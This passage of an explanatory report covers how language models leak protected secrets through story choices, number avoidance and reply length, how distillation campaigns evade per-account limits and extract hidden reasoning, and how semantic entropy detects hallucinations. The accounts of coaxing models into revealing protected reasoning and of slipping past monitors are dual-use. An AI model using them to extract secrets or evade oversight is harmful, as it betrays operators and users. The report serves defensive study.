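The short jokes leaked nothing that the test could detect. Opus produced the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secret words, so the joke could not help anyone tell those words apart. The number of free choices in a task may explain the leaks better than the length of the reply. The essays were nearly as long as the stories, yet only Llama's essays leaked. A story requires many choices about setting, characters and plot, and the secret word may affect which of several otherwise equally likely options the model picks. The fixed structure of a five-paragraph essay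 leaves fewer such choices.

A guesser that picks the right one of two options 79% of the time gains only about 0.26 bits of information, if its errors are equally likely either way. A 450-word story can carry thousands of bits, so measuring its size would not reveal so small a leak. The hint can still be enough to identify the word. When the guesser had up to 20 attempts and no list of candidates, it named the exact word for 14 of 30 stories by Opus and 13 of 30 by DeepSeek.

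Scores below 50% can also indicate a leak. Holtzman and West gave the models a stronger instruction to avoid every theme and image associated with the secret word. Opus, whose word was "patience", wrote about a man who smashes a plate and drives too fast. The guesser tended to choose the wrong story because the right one looked unusually unlike the secret. For GPT-5.4, the guesser was right only 8.8% of the time, so an observer who reversed its answers would be right 91.2% of the time. This is a leak of 0.57 bits, more than twice the best result under the ordinary instruction.

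The stronger instruction did protect the word from a reader who had no candidates in mind. Across seven models, the guesser could name the word from 45 of 210 stories before and only 2 after. Whether the instruction helps therefore depends on what the observer wants to learn, which g-leakage represents with a gain function.

An operator, unlike an outsider, can give its monitor the secret, so an LLM judge could check whether a story resembles the secret word. But the judge would normally see one story rather than a pair, and many harmless stories involve music or the sea. It could also miss a story that avoids the secret word. When Sonnet received the stronger instruction, it set 10 or 11 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, but the story whose secret was "lighthouse" took place in a hospital waiting room. A judge looking for hints of a lighthouse would have flagged most of the other stories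 and passed that one.

Holtzman and West tested single words and creative writing, with prompts that contained little besides the secret and the task. Real prompts contain much more text that could affect the reply, and many business tasks give the model less freedom than writing a story does.

### Numbers that a reply never states

*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) found similar effects with numbers. The researchers placed a random number in the instructions of eight commercial models, told each model to keep it private, and gave it unrelated tasks. The models refused every direct request for the number. The researchers then measured how well a detector trained on one model's replies could recover the number from new replies.

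With two-digit numbers, the detector recovered every number in the test from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With four digits, it recovered the complete number in 82% of cases from Opus and 44% from Gemini. A blind guess is right once in 10,000 times, so the min-entropy leakage for Opus is about 13.0 of 13.3 bits. With eight digits, the detector got 41% of the individual digits right for Gemini, compared with 10% by chance.

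These are the best results across many kinds of request and several versions of the detector. The digits leaked mainly when the task was to write a list of random numbers as long as the secret. Two-digit secrets had almost no detectable effect on open-ended writing and conversations. Two of the eight models, GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast, leaked nothing measurable about secrets of four or more digits.

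Another experiment used personal facts of the kind that assistants store about their users. Fairoze and colleagues gave Opus 15 randomly selected facts from one user's profile and set it everyday tasks, such as writing an email to explain changes in productivity at work. They then tested whether an LLM judge and a trained detector could tell if a particular fact had been supplied. One email mentioned four days of leave for court appearances, and both linked this to the right fact. Only the trained detector recognised that Opus had also been given a fact about two books on adoption, which the email did not mention.

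The main comparison uses the advantage over chance, which is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. The judge had an advantage of 0.058, and the detector trained on Opus had one of 0.319. For 1,000 replies written with a given fact and 1,000 written without it, the reported rates imply these results:

| Method | Flagged with the fact | Flagged without the fact | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
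| LLM judge | 82 | 24 | 0.058 |
| Trained detector | 638 | 319 | 0.319 |
| Trained detector, stricter threshold | 140 | 24 | 0.116 |

The trained detector's larger advantage comes with more than 13 times as many false alarms. When both methods raise equally few false alarms, the detector finds 14.0% of cases and the judge 8.2%. The judge was instructed to look for explicit repetition of a fact, so a semantic filter with broader instructions might find more. The result comes from one model and one user's profile, so it shows that a reply can reflect facts it does not mention, but not how often this happens in general.

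### How avoiding a number can reveal it

Fairoze and colleagues attribute the leaks of numbers largely to suppression, a model's tendency to avoid the value it has to protect. They measure it as follows:

suppression = 1 − P(secret) / P(chance)

P(secret) is the share of numbers in the model's replies that match the secret, and P(chance) is the share expected if every number of the secret's length were equally likely. For a two-digit secret, P(chance) is 1%. If the secret makes up only 0.4% of the numbers the model writes, suppression is 0.6. Suppression reaches 1 if the model never writes the secret.

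Suppose a model writes 1,000 two-digit numbers, choosing evenly among the 100 possibilities. Each number should appear about ten times, and any particular number has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of never appearing. If exactly one is missing, it is almost certainly the protected number. Real models do not choose evenly, so an observer also has to know which numbers a model normally favours.

The secret's absence from a list cannot alone explain the four-digit results, because even a long list omits most of the 10,000 possible numbers. The model may also avoid numbers that resemble the secret. This would fit the finding that leading digits were the easiest to recover, although the experiments did not establish exactly how the avoidance extends to similar numbers.

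Two results support the suppression account. When the instructions contained other numbers of the same length, the protected number was the only one the detector recovered more often than chance. Across the eight models, those that suppressed the secret more also tended to leak more, with a rank correlation of 0.95 (1 means the two orders match exactly). Most of that correlation comes from the difference between models that leak and models that barely do. Among the three leakiest, it falls to 0.50, too weak to distinguish from chance with so few models. Opus suppressed the secret slightly less than GPT-5.4 but leaked more.

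Changing the wording of the instruction provides more direct evidence. The detector recovered 64% of the digits from Opus when a long, formal policy forbade any disclosure, but only 5%, below the 10% expected by chance, when a single line asked the model to keep the secret private. The stricter instruction also made the number easier to recover from GPT-5.4. Gemini 3.1 Pro avoided the secret almost completely under every wording, and the detector recovered 66% to 71% of its digits.

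The attack depends on three conditions that may not hold. The observer must know which model wrote the replies, because models differ in how they avoid a number, though a detector trained on one model partly works on some others. The observer must also know how many digits the secret has. The prompt must single out the value as something to protect, because a general request for discretion gives the model no particular number to avoid.

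The detector's success also depends on the prompt. Fairoze and colleagues placed a two-digit secret in a personal memory file, surrounded by a biography full of other numbers. The share of secrets the detector recovered fell from 38% in the simple prompt to 3% in the cluttered one for Opus, and from 49% to 1% for GPT-5.4. For Gemini, it rose from 54% to 60%.

A pattern filter can make this kind of leak worse. If an operator blocks every reply that contains the protected number, readers never see it, and the number's absence can reveal the secret even if the model would have written it as often as any other number. With a two-digit secret, the filter would also block many harmless replies that contain the number by coincidence.

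Fairoze and colleagues suggest training models so that their replies stay nearly the same whatever the secret is. If the secret is a short number, the model should write it as often as chance would produce it. Nobody yet knows how to do the same for secrets in ordinary language, which have no fixed list of possible values. In some cases, an operator can avoid the problem by leaving the secret out of the prompt. For example, a bank's software can check a customer's code and tell the model only whether it was correct.

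### What the length of a reply reveals

A monitor can also look only at the length of replies. Fairoze and colleagues did this with 178 requests from real users and a one-digit secret. They removed every digit from the replies so that the secret could not appear in them. A detector given only the length of what remained recovered the secret in 26% to 71% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 10% by chance. The same detector did no better than chance when trained on randomly shuffled secrets.

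A volume-based filter measures reply length, the same quantity that carries the signal, but a token cap would not remove that signal. It would shorten only the longest replies, and the lengths of the others could still vary with the secret.

People who cannot read a reply can also learn something from its length. Encryption hides the words of a message but leaves its approximate size and timing visible to anyone who can observe the connection. In 2024, Weiss and colleagues studied chat assistants that sent each token separately as the model produced it, so the size of each encrypted message revealed the length of a token. They could often infer the topic of a reply, and sometimes much of its wording, from the sequence of token lengths.

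Providers including OpenAI and Cloudflare have since added padding, a random amount of meaningless data that hides the length of each token. Sending several tokens together has a similar effect. Neither change necessarily hides the approximate length of the whole reply or the time it takes to arrive.

Counting can give a firm guarantee here, because the number of possible sizes limits what a reply's size can reveal. Suppose a provider waits until a reply is complete, pads it to one of four fixed sizes and sends it after a fixed delay. Its size can then reveal at most two bits. An outsider guessing which of ten equally likely topics the reply concerns could improve their chance of being right from 10% to at most 40%. If all replies had the same size, the outsider would learn nothing from the size. The provider would then have to pad every short answer to the length of the longest one, and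 users could no longer read a reply while the model was writing it. Padding also would not hide a secret that affects the wording from the recipient, who still sees the text.

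## Detecting mass copying of a model through its answers

Someone can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. This produces a similar model without stealing any weights. Unlike leaking a four-digit code, which takes only one reply, distillation takes thousands or millions of replies, and every one of them may be harmless.

Distillation is also a standard, legitimate method that developers use to turn their own large models into smaller and cheaper ones. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, points out that some developers, including OpenAI, offer tools that let business customers make custom versions of a model in this way. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, objects in its *Issue Brief* (2026) to what it calls adversarial distillation, which can reproduce a model's core capabilities without its safety measures.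 An authorised customer and a rival can send identical requests, so no one can tell from a reply whether its recipient has permission to train on it.

### What a campaign collects

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of running campaigns to copy its Claude models. All three campaigns sought examples of Claude's strongest skills, such as writing code, using software tools and working through long tasks. A developer can train a model directly on such examples.

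DeepSeek's accounts also asked Claude to grade answers against a marking scheme. Grades are useful for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its better answers. Other prompts asked for acceptable ways to answer politically sensitive questions. Anthropic thinks this was probably to train DeepSeek's own models to steer conversations away from censored topics.

Distillers especially want the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. Anthropic and OpenAI normally show users only a summary. In some prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. This yields similar training material even when the original reasoning is hidden.

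OpenAI tried to measure how much a model's hidden reasoning helps someone copy it. *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes an experiment in which two copies of one model learned from a stronger model's work on programming and defensive cybersecurity. One copy saw the exact reasoning, and the other saw only what a user sees. According to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), the copy that saw the exact reasoning usually did better at first. After further training, it stayed ahead only with the most computing power that OpenAI tested, and the other copy did better with less. Hiding the reasoning therefore makes replies less useful for training a copy, but still useful.

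The total text is small compared with a large model's weights. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges, each with a prompt and a reply. Sharma and colleagues measured an average of 607 tokens per reply on Anthropic's chat service. At that length, 16 million replies contain about 10 billion tokens, or 39 gigabytes of plain text, which is about 4% of the size of the 1 TB model in the bandwidth example. Long coding replies would raise the figure, but they would still count as ordinary traffic under a limit on outbound data.

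Useful collections of answers can be far smaller still. Mediafax's *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT*, a summary of a Reuters investigation, describes a 2024 study at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages, and used these in training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. A few busy customers could request that many answers in a month, so counting requests would not reliably detect such a project.

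### Why a limit on each account fails

Anthropic traced the 16 million exchanges to about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The average per account is

16,000,000 / 24,000 ≈ 670

Anthropic did not say how long the campaigns lasted. If they took a month, each account sent about 22 requests a day, no more than an office worker might send. A limit that allows for normal use could miss nearly all of these accounts.

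The average hides large differences. MiniMax had over 13 million exchanges, Moonshot over 3.4 million and DeepSeek over 150,000. Anthropic says that Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts. If that means fewer than 1,000, they averaged more than 3,400 exchanges each, which a limit would be more likely to catch. However, Moonshot used several types of account, which made it harder to see that they belonged together.

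Reports of later campaigns allow the same calculation. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* recounts that in June 2026 Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of generating 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* gives Anthropic's figures for ten days in which Moonshot passed its customers' requests on to Claude. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* gives OpenAI's figures for two days in July.

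| Campaign, as the target company reported it | Requests | Accounts or users | Average for each | Average for each per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, on Claude | over 16 million | about 24,000 | 670 | not stated |
| Alibaba, on Claude, 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | over 25,000 | 1,150 | 26 |
| Moonshot, on Claude, ten days | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 56 | 6 |
| OpenAI's models, 24 and 25 July | 16,000 | over 4,000 | 4 | 2 |

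Lowering the limit forces a campaign to use more accounts but does not stop it. The Alibaba campaign averaged 640,000 exchanges a day. With a limit of ten a day per account, it would have needed 64,000 accounts instead of 25,000, and many honest customers would have run out of requests by midday. Resellers that specialise in getting around Anthropic's restrictions can supply that many accounts. Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 at once, with new accounts replacing those Anthropic banned. The network also mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests, so even a suspicious account's history could be mostly innocent.

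### Volume, content and identity

To measure the size of a copying campaign, a provider has to decide which requests belong together and add them up across accounts. A typical prompt, in Anthropic's example, tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and base its insights on real data and "complete and transparent reasoning." Many honest analysts might write such a prompt, but Anthropic saw variations of such prompts tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

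Suppose 400 accounts each send 50 variations of the analyst prompt. Nobody would investigate an account for sending 50 requests, but together the accounts send 20,000. A filter that looked for one exact wording would count each variation separately, so software can find that total only by comparing the prompts' meanings before it counts them.

Repetition alone does not prove copying. A company that sells a data analysis product may attach the same instructions to every customer's question, sending thousands of near-identical prompts. It would normally use a few accounts in its own name, so a provider also needs evidence about who is behind the requests.

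Anthropic examined the timing of traffic as well as its volume. DeepSeek's accounts sent traffic in synchronised patterns, which suggested that one operator was dividing the work among them. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. These patterns helped expose coordination but would do little on their own to identify the operator, although Anthropic also checked the timing of the MiniMax campaign against the company's published product plans.

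The content of the prompts helped Anthropic tell copying from other heavy use. Ordinary customers ask about many things, whereas these accounts concentrated on a few skills that are valuable for training, and some asked the model to write out its reasoning. The content was much weaker evidence of who was responsible, because any developer might want better coding skills, and even the prompts about Chinese censorship could have come from several companies.

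Shared payment methods helped Anthropic link DeepSeek's accounts, while internet addresses and metadata (the technical details attached to each request) helped it name the companies. Anthropic says it traced metadata to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic expressed high confidence in all three attributions, but outsiders cannot check them because it did not publish the underlying records.

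### The joint advisory of September 2026

Some campaigns are spread over several providers, each of which sees only part of the traffic. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026), the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI urged model developers, cloud companies and resellers to compare what they see. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness.

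The agencies also recommended taking the type of customer into account when counting requests. A provider can compare an account's use with its subscription, look for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and watch for personal accounts that send as many requests as a large business. For example, 5,000 requests a week may be normal for a software company but odd for a personal subscription. This works better than a single limit for everyone, but it helps little when each account sends only four requests.

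Another recommendation is for providers to subtly alter replies when they suspect copying, to make them less useful for training. The agencies themselves report that the Chinese companies check the quality of replies to detect such countermeasures. A customer wrongly suspected of copying would also get worse answers without knowing why, and that mistake is harder to correct than an open refusal.

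The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after the original R1 appeared. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the list is weak evidence about how DeepSeek built the original versions.

### Four requests per user

The campaign that OpenAI disclosed on 30 September 2026 shows how little per-user counts can reveal. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* dates the earliest activity to the first week of July. The operators wanted the hidden chain of thought, which OpenAI calls protected reasoning. They manipulated conversations so that a model would reproduce the hidden text in its visible output. They did not break OpenAI's encryption or enter a database.

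Users in the campaign averaged four requests each over two days, so a volume limit would have caught almost none of them. OpenAI recognised the campaign by a pattern in the prompts. When it searched for related patterns, it found a cluster of more than 15,000 users, whose activity it says it had fully stopped by 28 July. According to the Tribune report, OpenAI also banned or restricted fraudulent accounts, tightened its checks on new ones, and limited how hidden reasoning can move between users, organisations and models. OpenAI also began to hold back streamed output that might expose reasoning.

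The 16,000 requests were attempts that OpenAI said were "not necessarily successful." Tom's Hardware noted that OpenAI gave no success rate and did not name the models involved. OpenAI attributed a core cluster of the activity to people associated with Moonshot but was unsure whether all the operators belonged to one group. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, observed that OpenAI gave no hard evidence for naming Moonshot.

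The outside evidence for the weakness itself is better. Independent researchers tested systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in early July and recovered hidden reasoning. After the companies acknowledged their report, the researchers could no longer carry out the same attacks. This supports the claim that the companies fixed the problem, at least for the methods the researchers knew.

### What the new defences achieved

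Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives an early estimate that new measures cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. The figure refers to reasoning tokens, whose number is now "10 to 100 times lower", according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. The estimate leaves out ordinary answers, so if a developer switched to training on those, the switch would count as a success for the defence. Anthropic can also count only the extraction it recognises, so a campaign it never noticed would be missing from the counts both before and after the measures.

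Anthropic now restricts which accounts and models can use a stored piece of reasoning, a measure that requires neither counting tokens nor reading meaning. According to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*, only the organisation that sent the original request can use stored reasoning from Claude Sonnet 5.5. Older models with weaker protections can no longer read the reasoning of newer ones.

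Anthropic also uses a two-stage classifier to block attempts to extract reasoning. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* puts its false-positive rate below 0.1%. Even a rate this low matters when the provider adds up results for each account. If the rate were exactly 0.1% and mistakes were independent, an honest customer who sent 670 requests would have about a 49% chance of at least one false flag. Banning accounts at the first flag would therefore remove about half of such customers. The chance of five or more false flags is about 1 in 1,500, so waiting for several flags would wrongly ban far fewer of them. However, mistakes may be concentrated in certain accounts, since someone who studies how models reason could trigger the classifier every day.

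Waiting for five flags would also miss every account that sends four requests. To address this, Anthropic links accounts that share wording, payment methods or timing, and says it has sometimes banned a group less than two hours after an operation began. One flag on each of 1,000 accounts could mean 1,000 false alarms if the customers are unconnected, but it is strong evidence of copying if all the flagged prompts resemble each other and one payment card links the accounts.

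The remaining measures penalize repeated attempts. Anthropic limits persistent offenders' usage, and since 24 September it has charged for some blocked requests, so an honest customer may occasionally pay for a request that the classifier blocked by mistake. Anthropic says it has turned away trillions of tokens of paying traffic.

In November 2026, OpenAI reported that it had used automated attackers to test whether they could recover the reasoning a model had produced for an earlier prompt. They succeeded 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. In another test, the attackers tried to extract the reasoning for the current request, and their success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*.

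| Reported figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: down 90 to 99% | Reasoning tokens that distillers extracted from Claude, as Anthropic estimates them |
| Anthropic: below 0.1% | Share of harmless requests that its classifier wrongly flags |
| OpenAI: 54.0% to 0.2% | Average success of test attacks on reasoning from an earlier prompt |
| OpenAI: 22.9% to 0.9% | Average success of test attacks on reasoning for the current request |

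An attacker who can choose between the two methods in OpenAI's tests will choose the more successful one, which worked 54.0% of the time before the change and 0.9% after it. The improvement against such an attacker is therefore about 60-fold, not the 270-fold calculated from the headline figure. The comparison is also between different versions of the model, not just different safeguards, and an average over six attacking models could hide one that does better than the rest.

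A lower success rate also makes a campaign easier to notice, because the classifier forces the attacker to send more requests, which gives the provider more to connect. An attacker needs about two attempts for each piece of reasoning at a 54.0% success rate and about 110 at 0.9%. Collecting 10,000 pieces at the lower rate would take more than a million attempts, all aimed at the same forbidden text.

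OpenAI says it acts every week against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts involved in copying. This figure does not measure how much copying goes undetected. All these results come from companies assessing their own systems, and both companies have asked the US government to act against distillation by Chinese rivals. They therefore have reason to stress both the scale of the problem and the success of their defences.

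### Replies from China and the accused companies

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the American allegations on 9 September 2026. It said the claims lacked factual and legal grounds and called distillation a widely used, neutral technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. China also threatened countermeasures if the United States used the allegations to hold back Chinese AI. At a July meeting with American officials in Chengdu, Chinese representatives had said they were willing to act in cases of proven theft.

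In July, Moonshot denied using distillation to create its Kimi K3 model. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had copied OpenAI's models. The joint advisory later claimed that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3. Z.AI, which Anthropic accused in October of trying to copy Claude's abilities for its GLM-5.3 model, did not immediately respond to Reuters.

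The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Distillation can be a neutral technique and still break a contract when a company uses fake accounts to get the data. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' outputs to develop competing models. The American agencies call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, while people in the Chinese industry also credit better algorithms and model designs. A provider's request logs cannot settle how much the copied answers contributed to a finished model, because that would require evidence about how the companies trained their models.

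### Conversations bought from someone else

A developer can also obtain a model's answers without sending it any requests. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign buyers have been purchasing logs of other people's conversations, held through legitimate accounts. The logs may come from a service that runs on an American model and records its users' questions and the answers they receive.

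A tutoring app with 100,000 students who each ask ten questions a day would generate 16 million exchanges in 16 days, as many as Anthropic counted in its February report. To the provider, the app would look like a growing business that pays its bills. The students ask about fractions and French verbs because they want to know the answers, so a classifier would correctly label their prompts as legitimate. If the app's owner later sells the logs to train another model, the copying happens entirely outside the provider's systems. Neither limiting volume nor reading the replies can detect it, because the conversations are the same whether or not anyone sells them.

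The provider can still control what the logs contain. If the students see only a summary of the model's reasoning, a buyer gets only the summary. OpenAI's experiment suggests that this makes the logs less useful but still leaves a good deal to learn from. Providers could also add a watermark, a faint statistical pattern in the wording of replies that may carry over into a model trained on them. A watermark might reveal the copying after the new model appears, but current methods produce enough false alarms that an accused developer could dispute the result.

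## Measuring uncertainty and quality by meaning rather than by length

Besides detecting copying campaigns, an operator has to catch a model's bad answers. Language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they state something false or unsupported in fluent prose. A pattern filter can't catch a wrong date, because it has the same format as a right one. One way to find such errors is to ask the model the same question several times and measure how much its answers vary. Researchers measure this variation with entropy, the average uncertainty in bits, and the result depends on whether they calculate it over words or over meanings.

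### Ten wordings of one answer

Suppose someone asks a model ten times for the capital of Australia and gets ten differently worded answers, such as "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra". If software treats each wording as a separate, equally likely outcome, the entropy is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, even though the model named the same city every time. If it groups the answers by meaning, all ten fall into one group and the entropy is 0. If five answers had named Canberra and five Sydney, there would be two equally likely meanings and the entropy would be 1 bit.

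Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced this second quantity as semantic entropy. Their method samples several answers, groups those that mean the same, and calculates the entropy over the groups:

semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c)

Here p(c) is the probability of meaning c, the sum of the probabilities of all answers that express it. In the paper's example, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. The entropy is 1.36 bits over the wordings but only 0.47 bits over the meanings, because the two Paris answers have the same meaning, with a combined probability of 0.9.

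Entropy over words also tends to grow with the length of an answer. If each token adds half a bit of uncertainty, a 10-token answer has 5 bits and a 40-token answer has 20, even if both express the same fact. Researchers often divide by the number of tokens to correct for this. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) also divides by the largest entropy the vocabulary allows. With either correction, "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" still count as different answers.

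### Telling whether two texts say the same thing

Kuhn and colleagues put two answers in the same group if each entails the other, meaning that each must be true whenever the other is. A small language model trained to recognize entailment labels each pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral. It reads the question along with each answer, because an answer such as "Canberra" does not state anything on its own. When Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 answers by hand, the model had correctly judged whether two answers meant the same thing 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another.

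Two other ways to compare texts take less computation. Word overlap counts the words the texts share. Embedding similarity uses a model to turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measures how close the lists are.

The methods disagree about the sentences "The drug is safe for children" and "The drug is not safe for children". All six words of the first sentence appear in the second, which has seven. A common overlap score doubles the number of shared words and divides by the total length of both texts, which gives

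2 × 6 / (6 + 7) = 0.92

The embeddings are usually close as well, since the sentences have the same subject and almost the same wording. An entailment model that works properly labels the pair a contradiction. A paraphrase of the first sentence gets a much lower overlap score than its negation does:

| Compared with "The drug is safe for children" | Word overlap | Embedding similarity | Entailment |
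|---|---|---|---|
| "The drug is not safe for children" | 0.92 | usually high | contradiction |
| "Children can take the medicine without risk" | 0.31 | usually high | each entails the other |

Software that groups answers by word overlap can separate paraphrases and put opposite claims together. Embeddings handle paraphrases better, but there may be no threshold that separates a paraphrase from a negation. Testing for entailment makes this distinction correctly but takes more computation, because a model has to process the texts in pairs.

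### The tests of 2024

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) tested the method more widely. They aimed to detect confabulations, which they define as wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next. For example, when asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes gave the right variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D.

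The test used 400 questions from each of five collections, which covered trivia, general knowledge, biology, real Google searches and school mathematics. Six open models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, answered in single sentences. The models did not see the passages containing the answers, because with them they would have made too few mistakes. For each question, Farquhar and colleagues calculated the entropy from ten sampled answers and had GPT-4 compare the model's main answer with a reference answer.

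They scored each method by its AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen correct answer as more certain than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. These are the averages over the 30 combinations of model and question set:

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true, after showing it the alternatives | 0.698 |
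| Entropy over words, adjusted for length | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's activations to predict correct answers | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy thus ranked about one pair in five in the wrong order, compared with nearly one in three for entropy over words. It also needed no labelled examples, unlike the trained classifier, which got worse when the test questions differed from its training questions. A simpler version uses the share of answers in each group, as in the Canberra example, instead of the model's probabilities. It performed about as well, and an operator can use it even when the model's provider reveals only the text.

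Some of the gain comes from counting meanings. In the 2023 experiments, a model with 30 billion parameters answered each trivia question ten times. Its answers had an average of 1.9 different meanings on questions it got right and 3.9 on those it got wrong. The number of meanings alone had an AUROC of 0.79 on these questions, close to the 0.83 of semantic entropy. On questions about supplied passages, the gap was larger, 0.66 to 0.77. The counting is trivial, but it is useful only after a model has read the answers and grouped them by meaning.

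A long reply makes many claims, and two versions may differ only because they mention different facts. Farquhar and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 write 21 short biographies and split them into 150 claims, 45 of them false. For each claim, a model wrote six questions that the claim might answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. Averaging semantic entropy over the six questions identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 directly whether each claim was likely to be true.

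### Consistent errors and faulty groups

If all ten answers give Sydney as the capital of Australia, the semantic entropy is 0, the same as when all ten give Canberra. The score measures only how much the answers vary, so it misses a mistake the model learned from its training data and repeats every time. Kuhn and colleagues add that the method does not protect against a model that deceives its users. Farquhar and colleagues included consistent errors in their tests, so the figure of 0.790 probably understates how well the method detects confabulations. It is still the relevant figure for an operator who wants to stop wrong answers of every kind.

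A similar problem arises when the method checks a single claim. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) samples 25 replies, labels each one as supporting the claim, contradicting it or neither, and calculates the entropy of the labels. If all 25 replies contradict the claim, they share one label and the entropy is again 0. An operator would have to look at the labels as well as the score to notice that the replies contradicted the model's own claim.

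The grouping can also go wrong. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes answered "1 October 1998" and sometimes "1998". The full date entails the year but not vice versa, so the method put the answers in separate groups and wrongly predicted a confabulation, an error that did not occur with entropy over words.

For the biographies, Farquhar and colleagues used a looser rule, which treats two answers as the same if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. This would group the two BSkyB answers together, but it can hide real disagreement. Suppose the first answer says a scientist worked in Europe, the second says Paris and the third says Berlin. If the software compares each new answer only with the first one in a group, both cities match "Europe" and all three answers end up in the same group.

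Some later methods avoid a yes-or-no decision about whether two answers mean the same thing. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) describes one that scores how similar each pair of answers is and analyses the resulting network. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) argues that small changes to a model can greatly alter the probabilities it assigns to its answers, and therefore recommends adjusting how much confidence to place in an entropy score. Calculating entropy from the share of answers in each group avoids using those probabilities directly, although a changed model may also produce different answers.

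### Cheaper estimates

For a reply of 150 tokens, like the bank assistant's, ten more answers mean about 1,500 extra tokens. Ten answers form 45 pairs, each with two directions to check, but in practice the entailment model needs fewer checks because it can compare each new answer with one member of each existing group. If all ten answers mean the same, nine comparisons are enough. The entailment model is also small, so most of the computation goes into generating the answers. Long texts need even more computation, and the 150 biographical claims required 2,700 new answers.

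*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) presents a statistical method that estimates semantic entropy from fewer sampled answers by making better use of each one. On average, the method needed 41% fewer answers to perform as well as other ways of estimating semantic entropy, or about six instead of ten.

*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes a way to avoid repeated sampling once the system is in use. Researchers first calculate semantic entropy as usual, from ten answers to each training question. They then train a linear probe, like Anthropic's probe for harmful exchanges, to predict that value from the model's activations during a single answer. *SEReDeEP* (2025) puts the resulting loss of precision at about 10%. According to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), newer probes can also check long answers, with less computation than repeated sampling.

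A probe trained on semantic entropy learns to predict how much a model's answers vary in meaning, not whether they are true, so even a perfect probe would give the same low score to a model that always answers "Sydney". A classifier trained on correct and incorrect answers could in principle catch such errors, but the one Farquhar and colleagues trained did worse overall, particularly on unfamiliar kinds of question.

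### Length as a sign of error

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that simply checking an answer's length often detects hallucinations as well as more elaborate methods do, or better. Wrong answers tended to be longer than right ones, and their lengths varied more.

Part of this success may come from how researchers decide which answers are wrong. Kuhn and colleagues, for example, counted an answer as correct if its word overlap with a reference answer exceeded 0.3. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "The capital of France is the city of Paris" shares one word with it and scores

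2 × 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.2

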